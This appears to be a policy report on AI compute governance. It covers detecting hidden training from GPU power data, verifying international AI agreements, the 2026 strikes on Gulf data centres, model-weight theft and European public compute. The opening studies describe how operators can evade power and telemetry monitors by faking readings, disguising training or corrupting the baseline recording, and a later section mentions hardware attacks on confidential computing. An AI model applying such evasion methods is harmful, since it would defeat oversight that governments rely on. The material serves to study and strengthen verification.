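Training leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use. The chips calculate together, exchange results, update the model and start again. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second, and power rises and falls with it. Inference has no such regular pattern because users' requests arrive at irregular times and need different amounts of work. Researchers have tested several ways to use power patterns to tell training from inference. The results look good, but they get worse when an operator tries to hide the training.

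The least burdensome method uses measurements that the chips already report. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a system that reads nine of these, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Without access to the code, weights or data, it identified training about 98% of the time across nine types of GPU. Detection fell to about 43% against the most effective attempt to disguise the training. The operator's own software supplies the measurements, so a dishonest operator could fake them.

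An inspector could avoid that problem by attaching a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. Their system distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing the system on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three disguises, but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the moment when the chip updates the model raised that to at least 98%. Disguising the work also slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would be expensive for a large developer.

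*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to check that GPUs run only the work their operator has declared. An inspector records the supply current during that work, and a monitor then flags anything different. The method needs no examples of forbidden training. In tests on one H200 GPU, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

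The weak point is the recording of normal work. If the operator runs training while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. Inspectors can sometimes catch this by running a known piece of training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm, but Kimpson found that some corrupted recordings pass this test.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. That rate is fine for a single chip, but across 50,000 separately monitored chips it would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. A real system would have to combine signals from many chips, and nobody has yet shown that this works in an operating data centre.

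Fitting one meter to a whole building would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Their best disguise hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of those runs. In small experiments, a developer using that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. These results come from simulated power data, and a non-AI machine with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the detector.

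Network traffic should also help inspectors tell training from inference, because chips that train a model together constantly send each other large amounts of data, while inference sends smaller answers to outside users. The four studies above tested only what inspectors can learn from the chips and their power supply, so they give no accuracy figure for traffic.

### Studies of how to verify an international agreement

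If governments agreed to limit or report large training runs, they would need a way to check on each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors must confirm both that declared work is what the operator says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work at a known or hidden data centre.

One proposal sets out six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that inspectors attach, such as sensors on the power supply or taps on the network between chips. The other three rely on people, through measures such as staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs to be built or seriously tested.

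The estimates of readiness have become more optimistic, at least for location. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated timed location checks as highly feasible but put them two to four years away, and worried that the H100's protection against tampering was too weak. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald judged that they could be in place within about a year. They rated ten checks in all, including these:

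| Check | Already in use? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Partly | Low |
| On-site inspections | Yes | High |
| Live video inspections | Partly | Medium |
| Calling in randomly chosen chips | No | High |
| Timing chips' replies | No | High |
| Thorough customer checks | Yes | Medium |
| Audits of how much compute customers use | No | Medium |

The fourth is simple. BIS would name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy. An owner who had smuggled them to China would struggle to get them back in time. Data centres already replace broken GPUs regularly, so removing a few more wouldn't disrupt them much. But BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, which it doesn't have, and a host government might object to embassies collecting equipment from private companies.

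Inspectors who rely on declared sites can miss secret work. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began to consider all the information it had about a country. For AI, the same approach would mean comparing chip sales, electricity use and satellite images, as well as inspecting declared data centres.

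Privacy is a common objection to location checks. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, reply that the signal timing used in these checks usually reveals little more than the country. They also suggest that a chip could work out its own position and report only that it was inside the permitted area. A customer worried about competitors or foreign spies would then give away very little.

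Power sensors raise a more serious security problem, because a foreign inspector could use them to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and even to reconstruct users' text. The best answer may be to collect less data. The accuracy of their method barely changed with 256 times fewer readings, and a meter for a whole building needs only two readings a second, which should reveal far less about any one model.

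Some governments also fear that a foreign power will be able to switch off their chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether its location feature could serve as a backdoor, which Nvidia denies. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip and that outsiders can read the code of the program operators install. That reassurance covers monitoring, but not the permit system in *5G CATS*, which would stop a chip whenever the inspector withheld permission. A state that bought such chips would have to trust whoever ran the landmark servers not to stop the chips over an unrelated dispute.

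### Why inference is harder to oversee

The power tests above raise no alarm when they correctly identify inference, even if the model is attacking hospitals from a rented data hall. To find out what the model is doing, an inspector has to read its questions and answers, or get a report from someone who can read them.

A developer that runs the model itself can see users' conversations and cut off anyone who asks for help with an attack. But a large service has millions of users, most of them harmless, and a government that demanded to read everything would be running a mass surveillance programme. If the customer runs its own copy, the developer can't see the conversations, and the data centre operator may see only encrypted traffic.

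Small sites are even harder to oversee. Four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, at a little over 100 kilowatts each, can stay below the EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold, and a cluster of 700 H100s falls under the 12-million-TPP limit in the American rule. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much compute. Oversight of only the largest data centres would miss those uses.

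Inference can move between countries quickly. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in about 13 minutes. The new site needs chips that can run the model, but it doesn't need to repeat the months of training, so the owner can quickly replace a copy that a government shuts down.

Very large services are easier to find, because a company that serves hundreds of millions of people needs enormous data centres and wants customers to know about it. A government can require such a company to keep records, report serious misuse and let officials test the model. The government is much less likely to find a copy of a model running on a few racks abroad, so its best opportunity to learn what that copy can do is before the developer releases the weights.

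## What happens to hosted compute in a war or a political dispute?

A government that depends on compute abroad can lose it within hours. In March 2026, Iranian drones knocked out Amazon data centres in two Gulf states, and six months later Amazon gave up on recovering some of the data. Companies have also cut off foreign customers during political disputes. Someone might also steal a model hosted abroad without leaving any sign, because copying a model doesn't stop it working.

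### The March 2026 drone strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, objects hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to company updates reported in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*. By the next morning another site had lost power, and customers couldn't start new servers anywhere in AWS's UAE region. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

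The drones caused only part of the damage directly. The strikes also cut the power supply, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech retelling of a Business Insider story, describes an internal Amazon report on one building. Only 14 racks of rental servers were out of service and five others were affected, but water had leaked in and the cooling had failed.

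Many more customers lost service because of how AWS arranges its backups. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that each AWS region has at least three "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, the others take over its work. The drones disabled two of the three UAE zones almost at once, so recovery plans that relied on a neighbouring zone failed. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers were responsible for their own backups farther away.

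Banking apps, payment platforms and food delivery services stopped working across the Gulf. AWS advised customers to recover their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and was fully running again the next day, according to Centrum.cz.

Customers in Bahrain had more warning. After the March strike, AWS began recommending that they leave its Bahrain region, and most did before damage to a second zone in April took the whole region offline. In September AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring what remained there, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It also couldn't restore anything customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. By then AWS had restored five services in each region, and more than 130 in the UAE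 and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted (Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* story). AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

The UAE usually has strict rules about keeping companies' data in the country, but it let some organisations move theirs abroad while AWS made repairs. Such rules give a government legal control over data, but in a small country they also keep every copy within range of the same drones.

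American and Israeli forces also attacked data centres, reportedly bombing at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). SMEX, a digital rights group, says one of them reportedly had links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that claimed responsibility for the Amazon strikes.

### New threats, new designs and dearer insurance

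In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including G42 and several US technology companies. In April the country's armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed the site of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times carried. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted, so a drone aimed at the base could hit the data centre by mistake.

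The threats resumed in October, when Iran's parliamentary speaker told governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies (EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026)). Iran has also drawn up plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel resume their strikes, according to officials cited in EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece’s largest solar projects*. Cutting the cables could isolate a data centre even if drones had not hit it.

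Besides spreading out the Abu Dhabi campus, Emirati officials are considering putting military data inside mountains in the north of the country. They also plan to add interceptors and jamming equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf before the war, told EnterpriseAM that sites can be hardened but that the cost makes the business case "much more challenging". A data centre's enormous chillers must sit in the open air, so they remain an obvious target even if a concrete roof covers the chips.

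Construction on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects has mostly continued, and in September Microsoft announced plans to invest over $10 billion in the region by 2030. The outlook for new commitments is less clear. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus in September, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, although OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress.

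Insurance has become a serious obstacle. Standard property policies exclude war, and many Gulf businesses had dropped separate war cover to save money. A month into the war, that cover typically cost 6 to 8% of a property's value, up from well under 1% in peacetime, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. At 6%, insuring the whole $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster would cost $1.8 billion.

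Insurers are unlikely to sell that much cover anyway. In December a broker told the *Financial Times* that a project which could get $250 million of war cover last year now struggles to find more than $50 million. The same report, which the Greek business site ot.gr (2026) summarises, describes two data centres in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, that Google uses. Natixis, the bank that lent money for them, demanded war insurance before refinancing. It also wanted to widen the contract clause on events beyond either party's control, but Google's parent company refused. A Saudi state insurer took on the risk and passed it to reinsurers in London. For sites as large as Stargate UAE, the host government will probably have to bear most of the risk.

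### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a civilian object that may not be attacked unless it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to the March strikes. A data centre where an army stores intelligence or runs targeting software would pass, but its owner having a Pentagon contract would not be enough, because only the use of that particular site counts.

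Timing also matters. If an army trained a model at a site before the war and now runs it elsewhere, the earlier training doesn't make the site a target. A training site may therefore have more legal protection than a much smaller site that runs a model to answer soldiers' questions during the fighting, unless the army plans to use the training site again.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish a site's role before striking it, and must treat the site as civilian if in doubt. There is no public evidence that any armed force used the sites, and the US military normally keeps its cloud data in the United States or on its own bases. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a post on an international law blog, calls the strikes likely war crimes, while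 the Just Security analysis says there is too little public information to judge them conclusively. On what is known, Iran has the weaker case, but proof of a military customer would change that.

If armed forces and civilians share a data centre, the whole building becomes a lawful target once the military part qualifies as a military objective. The attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and governments disagree about which harm counts. Suppose ten racks hold military systems and 990 hold hospital records. The United States and Israel would treat the building as one military object and leave the hospital's racks out of the calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count them. All three would count patients' deaths if the attacker could foresee that the hospital would fail without its records, but none would count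 people being unable to check their bank balances.

A customer state gets very little extra protection for its hosted systems. A data embassy treaty binds the host's officials but not a third country that fires missiles. Calling the systems "critical" or "essential" makes no legal difference, as an article in Just Security explains. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a red cross that computers can read, but it is for hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations, so the customer state's tax office couldn't use it.

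A customer can reduce the risk of attack by refusing to share a building with armed forces. Countries at war must take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as keeping military systems separate from civilian ones, but their commanders can decide that separation is impractical. Customers also struggle to find out about military tenants, because operators rarely reveal who else is in the building. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that an army whose cloud services run in neutral countries could also draw attacks there.

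Suing afterwards may not help much. An operator can often escape its obligations by arguing that war was beyond its control. Hickey and colleagues note that a generally worded clause may excuse the operator only if the event was unforeseeable, which will be hard to argue for any Gulf contract signed since March. Operators may have claims against a host state that failed to protect their investment, depending on the treaty between the host and the operator's home state, but national security exceptions can defeat those claims.

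### Could someone steal the models?

An intelligence service that wants a model will usually prefer to copy it quietly. The weights of a very large model fit on a portable drive, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. When the model is hosted abroad, the host government has unusual opportunities to get the weights, because it can recruit the site's technicians or threaten their families, and it may control the company that owns the building.

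The standard scale for model weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
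| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the best state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Developers have aimed for the lower and middle levels of RAND's security scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the scale and recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model to stop criminal groups and most other thieves. It did not aim to stop states that target the company specifically, or sophisticated insiders. The host country's intelligence service could fall into both groups if it recruited someone on the site's staff.

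Confidential computing, which isolates a running model from the operator's administrators, would make copying harder, but the host may be able to physically access the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from supposedly protected systems and showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing.

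The best-known leaks have been much less sophisticated. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024 Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had given copies to others, as it would have to do for a government that wants a private copy of a model in its data embassy.

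War makes a copy harder to guard. After an attack, guards may leave while firefighters and repair crews come in, and disks can sit for months in a building that the operator's staff can't safely enter. In its notice, *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*, Amazon rightly put the safety of its staff first. Encryption protects the data on the disks if the keys are stored elsewhere.

The US government no longer requires a licence to send closed model weights abroad, and the security terms it agreed with G42 are secret. For now, the developer largely decides how well to protect a copy of its weights in Abu Dhabi. It could keep its strongest model at home and send abroad only models whose loss it could accept.

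### Cutting off a customer

A company can stop serving a foreign customer much faster than an army can destroy a data centre. The most disputed example involves Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025 after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

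Microsoft denied having stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it was in contact with the court during the process that led to the disconnection of the "sanctioned official". The two versions of events are compatible, because Khan could lose his account while the court kept the rest. It isn't clear from the public statements who made the final decision. The court later chose to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

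In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. An American company had applied European sanctions in India, which hadn't adopted them. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Microsoft can also act without a government order. In autumn 2025 it stopped providing some cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The unit had reportedly used Microsoft servers in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Israel's armed forces probably still had cloud services, since they also used Amazon's.

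Even the United States needs time to replace an AI supplier. When the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to keep the company's Claude models in military systems for up to six months. A small state whose tax office depended on one foreign model would probably need longer.

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the other side withdraws:

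| What stops | Who can stop it | When the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| A model that the developer runs | Developer | At once |
| Rented servers | Operator | At once |
| Software updates | Chip maker | Over months, as security holes accumulate |
| Spare parts | Chip maker, or its home state | Over months or years, as chips fail |
| New chips | Chip maker, or its home state | At the next expansion or upgrade |

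A government that owns its chips and runs an open-weight model with its own staff could keep the model running for a long time. If 5% of its chips failed each year, a cluster of 10,000 would still have about 9,000 after two years. The government would fall behind as newer models needed better hardware, but its hospitals could keep using the old model.

The US government has this slower kind of leverage over G42. If G42's licence exemption lapses in April 2027, the chips already in Abu Dhabi won't stop working. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42, and thinks the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees commercial benefits and no evidence of risk. The US pause of its technology deal with Britain didn't turn off any machines either.

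A remote switch inside the chips would change this. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers could find and use them too. Its location software can't disable chips. But chipmakers could build such a switch. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Location checks that depend on regular permits would carry the same risk of remote shutdown.

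### One site or many?

Keeping systems at several sites protects against a single attack only if the sites can't all fail together. The AWS zones in the UAE were in separate buildings, but all were exposed to the same war. The UAE's plan to spread its AI campus around the country has the same weakness, although an attacker would need more drones. Iran had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE by September. The sites would still share a government and probably some undersea cables.

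A data embassy in a distant country is a better backup because one conflict is less likely to destroy both sites. If each site has a 5% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. A state that kept one encrypted copy of its records in Luxembourg and another in the Gulf would still have had the Luxembourg copy in March.

AI systems benefit less, because copying the weights is easy but replacing the chips isn't. A government that lost 10,000 GPUs would have to look for replacements at the same time as everyone else who had lost theirs. It could reserve capacity at another site in advance, or pay for spare machines that usually do less urgent work. That is affordable for a model that answers civil servants' questions, but a large training run would need a second cluster, so its developer is more likely to save its progress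 elsewhere and accept a long delay.

Every extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another chance. If a thief has a 2% chance of success at each site in a year, a developer with five sites has almost a 10% chance of losing the model:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

RAND researchers recommended keeping model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is the opposite of spreading copies across countries to protect them in wartime. Governments can partly resolve this problem by treating open and closed models differently. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so it can run in as many countries as the government can afford. A developer's most capable closed model should have very few copies, even if a military strike could then interrupt the service.

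Adding hosts also gives more governments power over part of the system. One unfriendly host can't shut down everything, which helps a small state that fears political pressure. But each host can seize its own copy or order the operator to disclose data, and the customer has to negotiate entry, emergency powers and exit separately with each one. The choice of countries matters as much as the number. If the same American cloud company runs two sites, the service could survive a missile strike on either one, but a single decision in Washington could shut down both.

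## Can countries gain control of AI by pooling publicly owned compute?

Countries that pool public compute can decide who uses their machines and for what, and no foreign company can suddenly switch off their AI. But they gain little control over the developers of the most powerful models, who have far more chips than any public body. Europe has gone furthest with pooling, through EuroHPC, but private companies will lead its next and largest projects.

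### How EuroHPC works

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a legal body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers for its members. The European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* puts EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 at about €7 billion. The EU was to pay about €3 billion, the participating countries together about the same, and private members €900 million. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* raised the EU's maximum contribution to €4.12 billion, which the countries must at least match.

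Every EuroHPC supercomputer must be located in an EU country. Under the founding regulation (EUR-Lex), EuroHPC owns each machine alone or jointly, and a "hosting entity", often a national computing centre, runs it. EuroHPC paid 35% of the cost of Bulgaria's machine, Discoverer, according to the machine's website.

In return for its money, the EU gets a percentage of each machine's time. Researchers, public bodies and companies apply for that time in open calls, and EuroHPC's governing board approves the winning projects. The EU has half the board's votes, and the participating countries share the other half. Most of the time goes to publicly funded research, public services and innovation by smaller companies.

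A non-EU country can apply to join if it is associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or Digital Europe, which funds digital technology. Norway, Iceland, Serbia and Türkiye are members. The UK joined in May 2024, mainly to give British researchers better access to funding for supercomputing research, according to the UK government. Switzerland now has a seat on the board too. But non-EU members can't host the machines or vote on which of the planned "gigafactories" to fund.

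### AI factories and gigafactories

An AI factory is a EuroHPC site that combines an AI supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC has chosen 19 sites in 16 countries. Germany, Poland and Spain have two each, and the others are in Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, France, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Investment in the first seven totals €1.5 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*.

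The 2026 regulation concedes that even the best AI factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It therefore created the AI gigafactory, a much larger site for both training and inference. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven, in two sizes. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describe the terms:

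| | Smaller projects | Larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| Chips in phase one, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory | At least as many | Up to twice as many |
| Chips in phase two, on the same comparison | Three times as many | At least four times as many |
| Maximum EU money per project | €100 million, then €400 million | €200 million, then €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

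The deadline was originally 12 November for all projects. EuroHPC moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It later gave the smaller projects until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and the larger ones until the end of December. The Commission still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year. Operations would begin within 18 months of signing, so probably in 2028.

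If all seven projects got the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion. Governments would at least match that, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only the €1 billion for phase one comes from the current EU budget. The other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that EU governments and the European Parliament haven't agreed on.

The gigafactories will also differ from the supercomputers in who owns them. The regulation let EuroHPC either buy a share of the chips or commit to buying computing time. The call for bids uses the second option, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an article by Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure. EuroHPC will therefore be a large customer of the gigafactories but will own none of their chips.

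The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and if governments only match that, the public share will be about a third. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calculates that 17% of a €4 billion investment is €680 million. He thinks the scheme looks more like a subsidy for private companies than a traditional public resource.

The private companies aren't sure that the subsidy is big enough. In a report relayed by Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, bidders complained that public money covers part of the cost of the chips but none of the buildings, staff or electricity, and doubted that many European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. But Telefónica is bidding with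 the Spanish government and the Santander bank, and a Nordic and Baltic group wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

Governments will keep some control through a public body for each site, made up of the Commission and the countries funding the site. The operator needs this body's approval before changing the site's ownership or strategic purpose, moving critical assets out of the EU, or giving access to a foreign customer that might threaten EU security. The lead member of each consortium must be headquartered in the EU and under European control.

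These safeguards have a large gap. Open Future points out that the call lets global cloud companies act as anchor customers (big early buyers that make a project viable), and that their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". An American cloud company could rent much of a "sovereign" European site and serve its own customers from it. The call allows this because European demand alone may not fill the buildings at first.

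### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's separate proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act, published on 3 June 2026, could create some of that European demand. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and would give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is safe from foreign control. Services would fall into four levels of assurance, and the most sensitive work would need the most protection.

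The European Parliament and EU governments still have to approve the Act before it becomes law. In November 2026 the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on it, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report, which isn't Parliament's final position. They want common EU standards and accredited auditors because they fear providers will otherwise choose whichever country's label is easiest to get, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They would also require private companies in critical sectors such as energy and health care to assess whether their most important systems need stronger protection.

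Many of the objections come from outside the EU, where providers call the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The think tank ECIPE estimated that the proposal would cost €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's highest estimate, mostly because companies would have to rewrite software built for American clouds. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. The total includes up to €80 billion for private companies, many of which may never have to comply.

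### Canada and other middle powers

Canada has spent heavily on compute at home and signed agreements abroad, but the agreements share very little compute. Under its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024, it set aside up to C$2 billion: up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million for data centres that companies and universities build, and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for compute. An early award of up to C$240 million helped the Canadian developer Cohere buy capacity in a new data centre that the American company CoreWeave was to run.

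In January 2024 Canada and the UK signed a memorandum agreeing to explore ways to give researchers and companies affordable compute and to share capacity for fields such as biomedicine. Canada and Germany agreed to cooperate on AI in December 2025 and launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" in February 2026. Canada's November 2025 memorandum with the UAE was mostly about investment in data centres. None of these texts reserved a number of chips or hours for the partner country, so they shared no capacity when signed. The US–UK technology deal offered a little more, since researchers could apply through existing schemes.

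EuroHPC may be more useful to Canada than its own agreements. Canada joined part of Horizon Europe in 2024, and South Korea followed in 2025. Under the 2026 regulation, users in associated countries can get some of the EU's computing time at the gigafactories, and their governments can apply to join EuroHPC.

In Asia, an arrangement between Japan and Singapore lets Singaporean researchers apply for time on Fugaku, Japan's national supercomputer. Fugaku has no GPUs. Its peak speed at 16-bit precision equals that of about 2,200 H100s, and Singapore's researchers share the machine with all its other users. The Gulf states have much more modern hardware, but their AI companies G42 and Humain mainly sell capacity to customers and don't pool it with other governments.

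### Public and private sites compared

Europe's largest public AI machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. It is among the world's ten most powerful systems in the ranking covered by EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But that ranking uses a test designed for scientific computing, and most companies don't enter their AI clusters.

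| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and German partners | About 24,000 | About 16 megawatts |
| A full-size gigafactory, planned | A mostly private consortium | About 250,000 | Up to 260 MVA (roughly 250 megawatts) in Portugal's bid |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | About 1.5 million | 946 megawatts for the computers alone |

Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2's power is from September 2026. The gigafactory figure assumes 100,000 chips, the maximum given in ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). It also assumes that each chip is as fast as 2.5 H100s, roughly the speed of Nvidia's B200. Newer chips would raise the figure, but private companies will buy those too.

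By these numbers Colossus 2 has about 60 times JUPITER's computing power and uses about 60 times as much electricity. If all seven gigafactories reached phase two, they would hold about 576,000 chips:

(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) × 24,000 = 576,000

At the same assumed chip speed, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the EU's whole programme would roughly match one American site now running.

JUPITER can still train a fairly large model. If its chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the whole machine would perform about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A training run using all of it would reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about 12 days, but would take 20 months to match Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many projects share the machine, so no developer could have all of it for nearly that long.

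A full-size gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months if it did nothing else. If the run could use only the third of the gigafactory's time set aside for public use, it would take almost six months. By 2028, when the first sites might open, frontier developers will probably be using far more compute.

Fine-tuning, or adapting a finished model to a task such as translating court documents, takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. Pooled public compute is also enough for scientific research and most safety testing, although a government can test a closed model on its own chips only if the developer provides a copy.

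Public compute is also big enough to run AI for public services. If a million civil servants each get 5,000 words of answers during an eight-hour day, the service must produce about 174,000 words a second. If one chip produces 200 words a second across all its users, the service needs about 870 chips. A model that writes ten words of hidden reasoning for every word of its answer would need about 9,500 chips, or 40% of JUPITER's total.

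### What does the owner control?

The main argument for public ownership is that the owner of a machine sets the conditions for using it. Applicants for time on a EuroHPC supercomputer have to explain their project first, whereas a commercial cloud customer may need only a payment method and, increasingly, proof of identity. The public computing centre then runs the machine and keeps the usage records. If it saw a project using 20 times the compute requested, it could stop the work that day without getting a court order or asking a foreign company.

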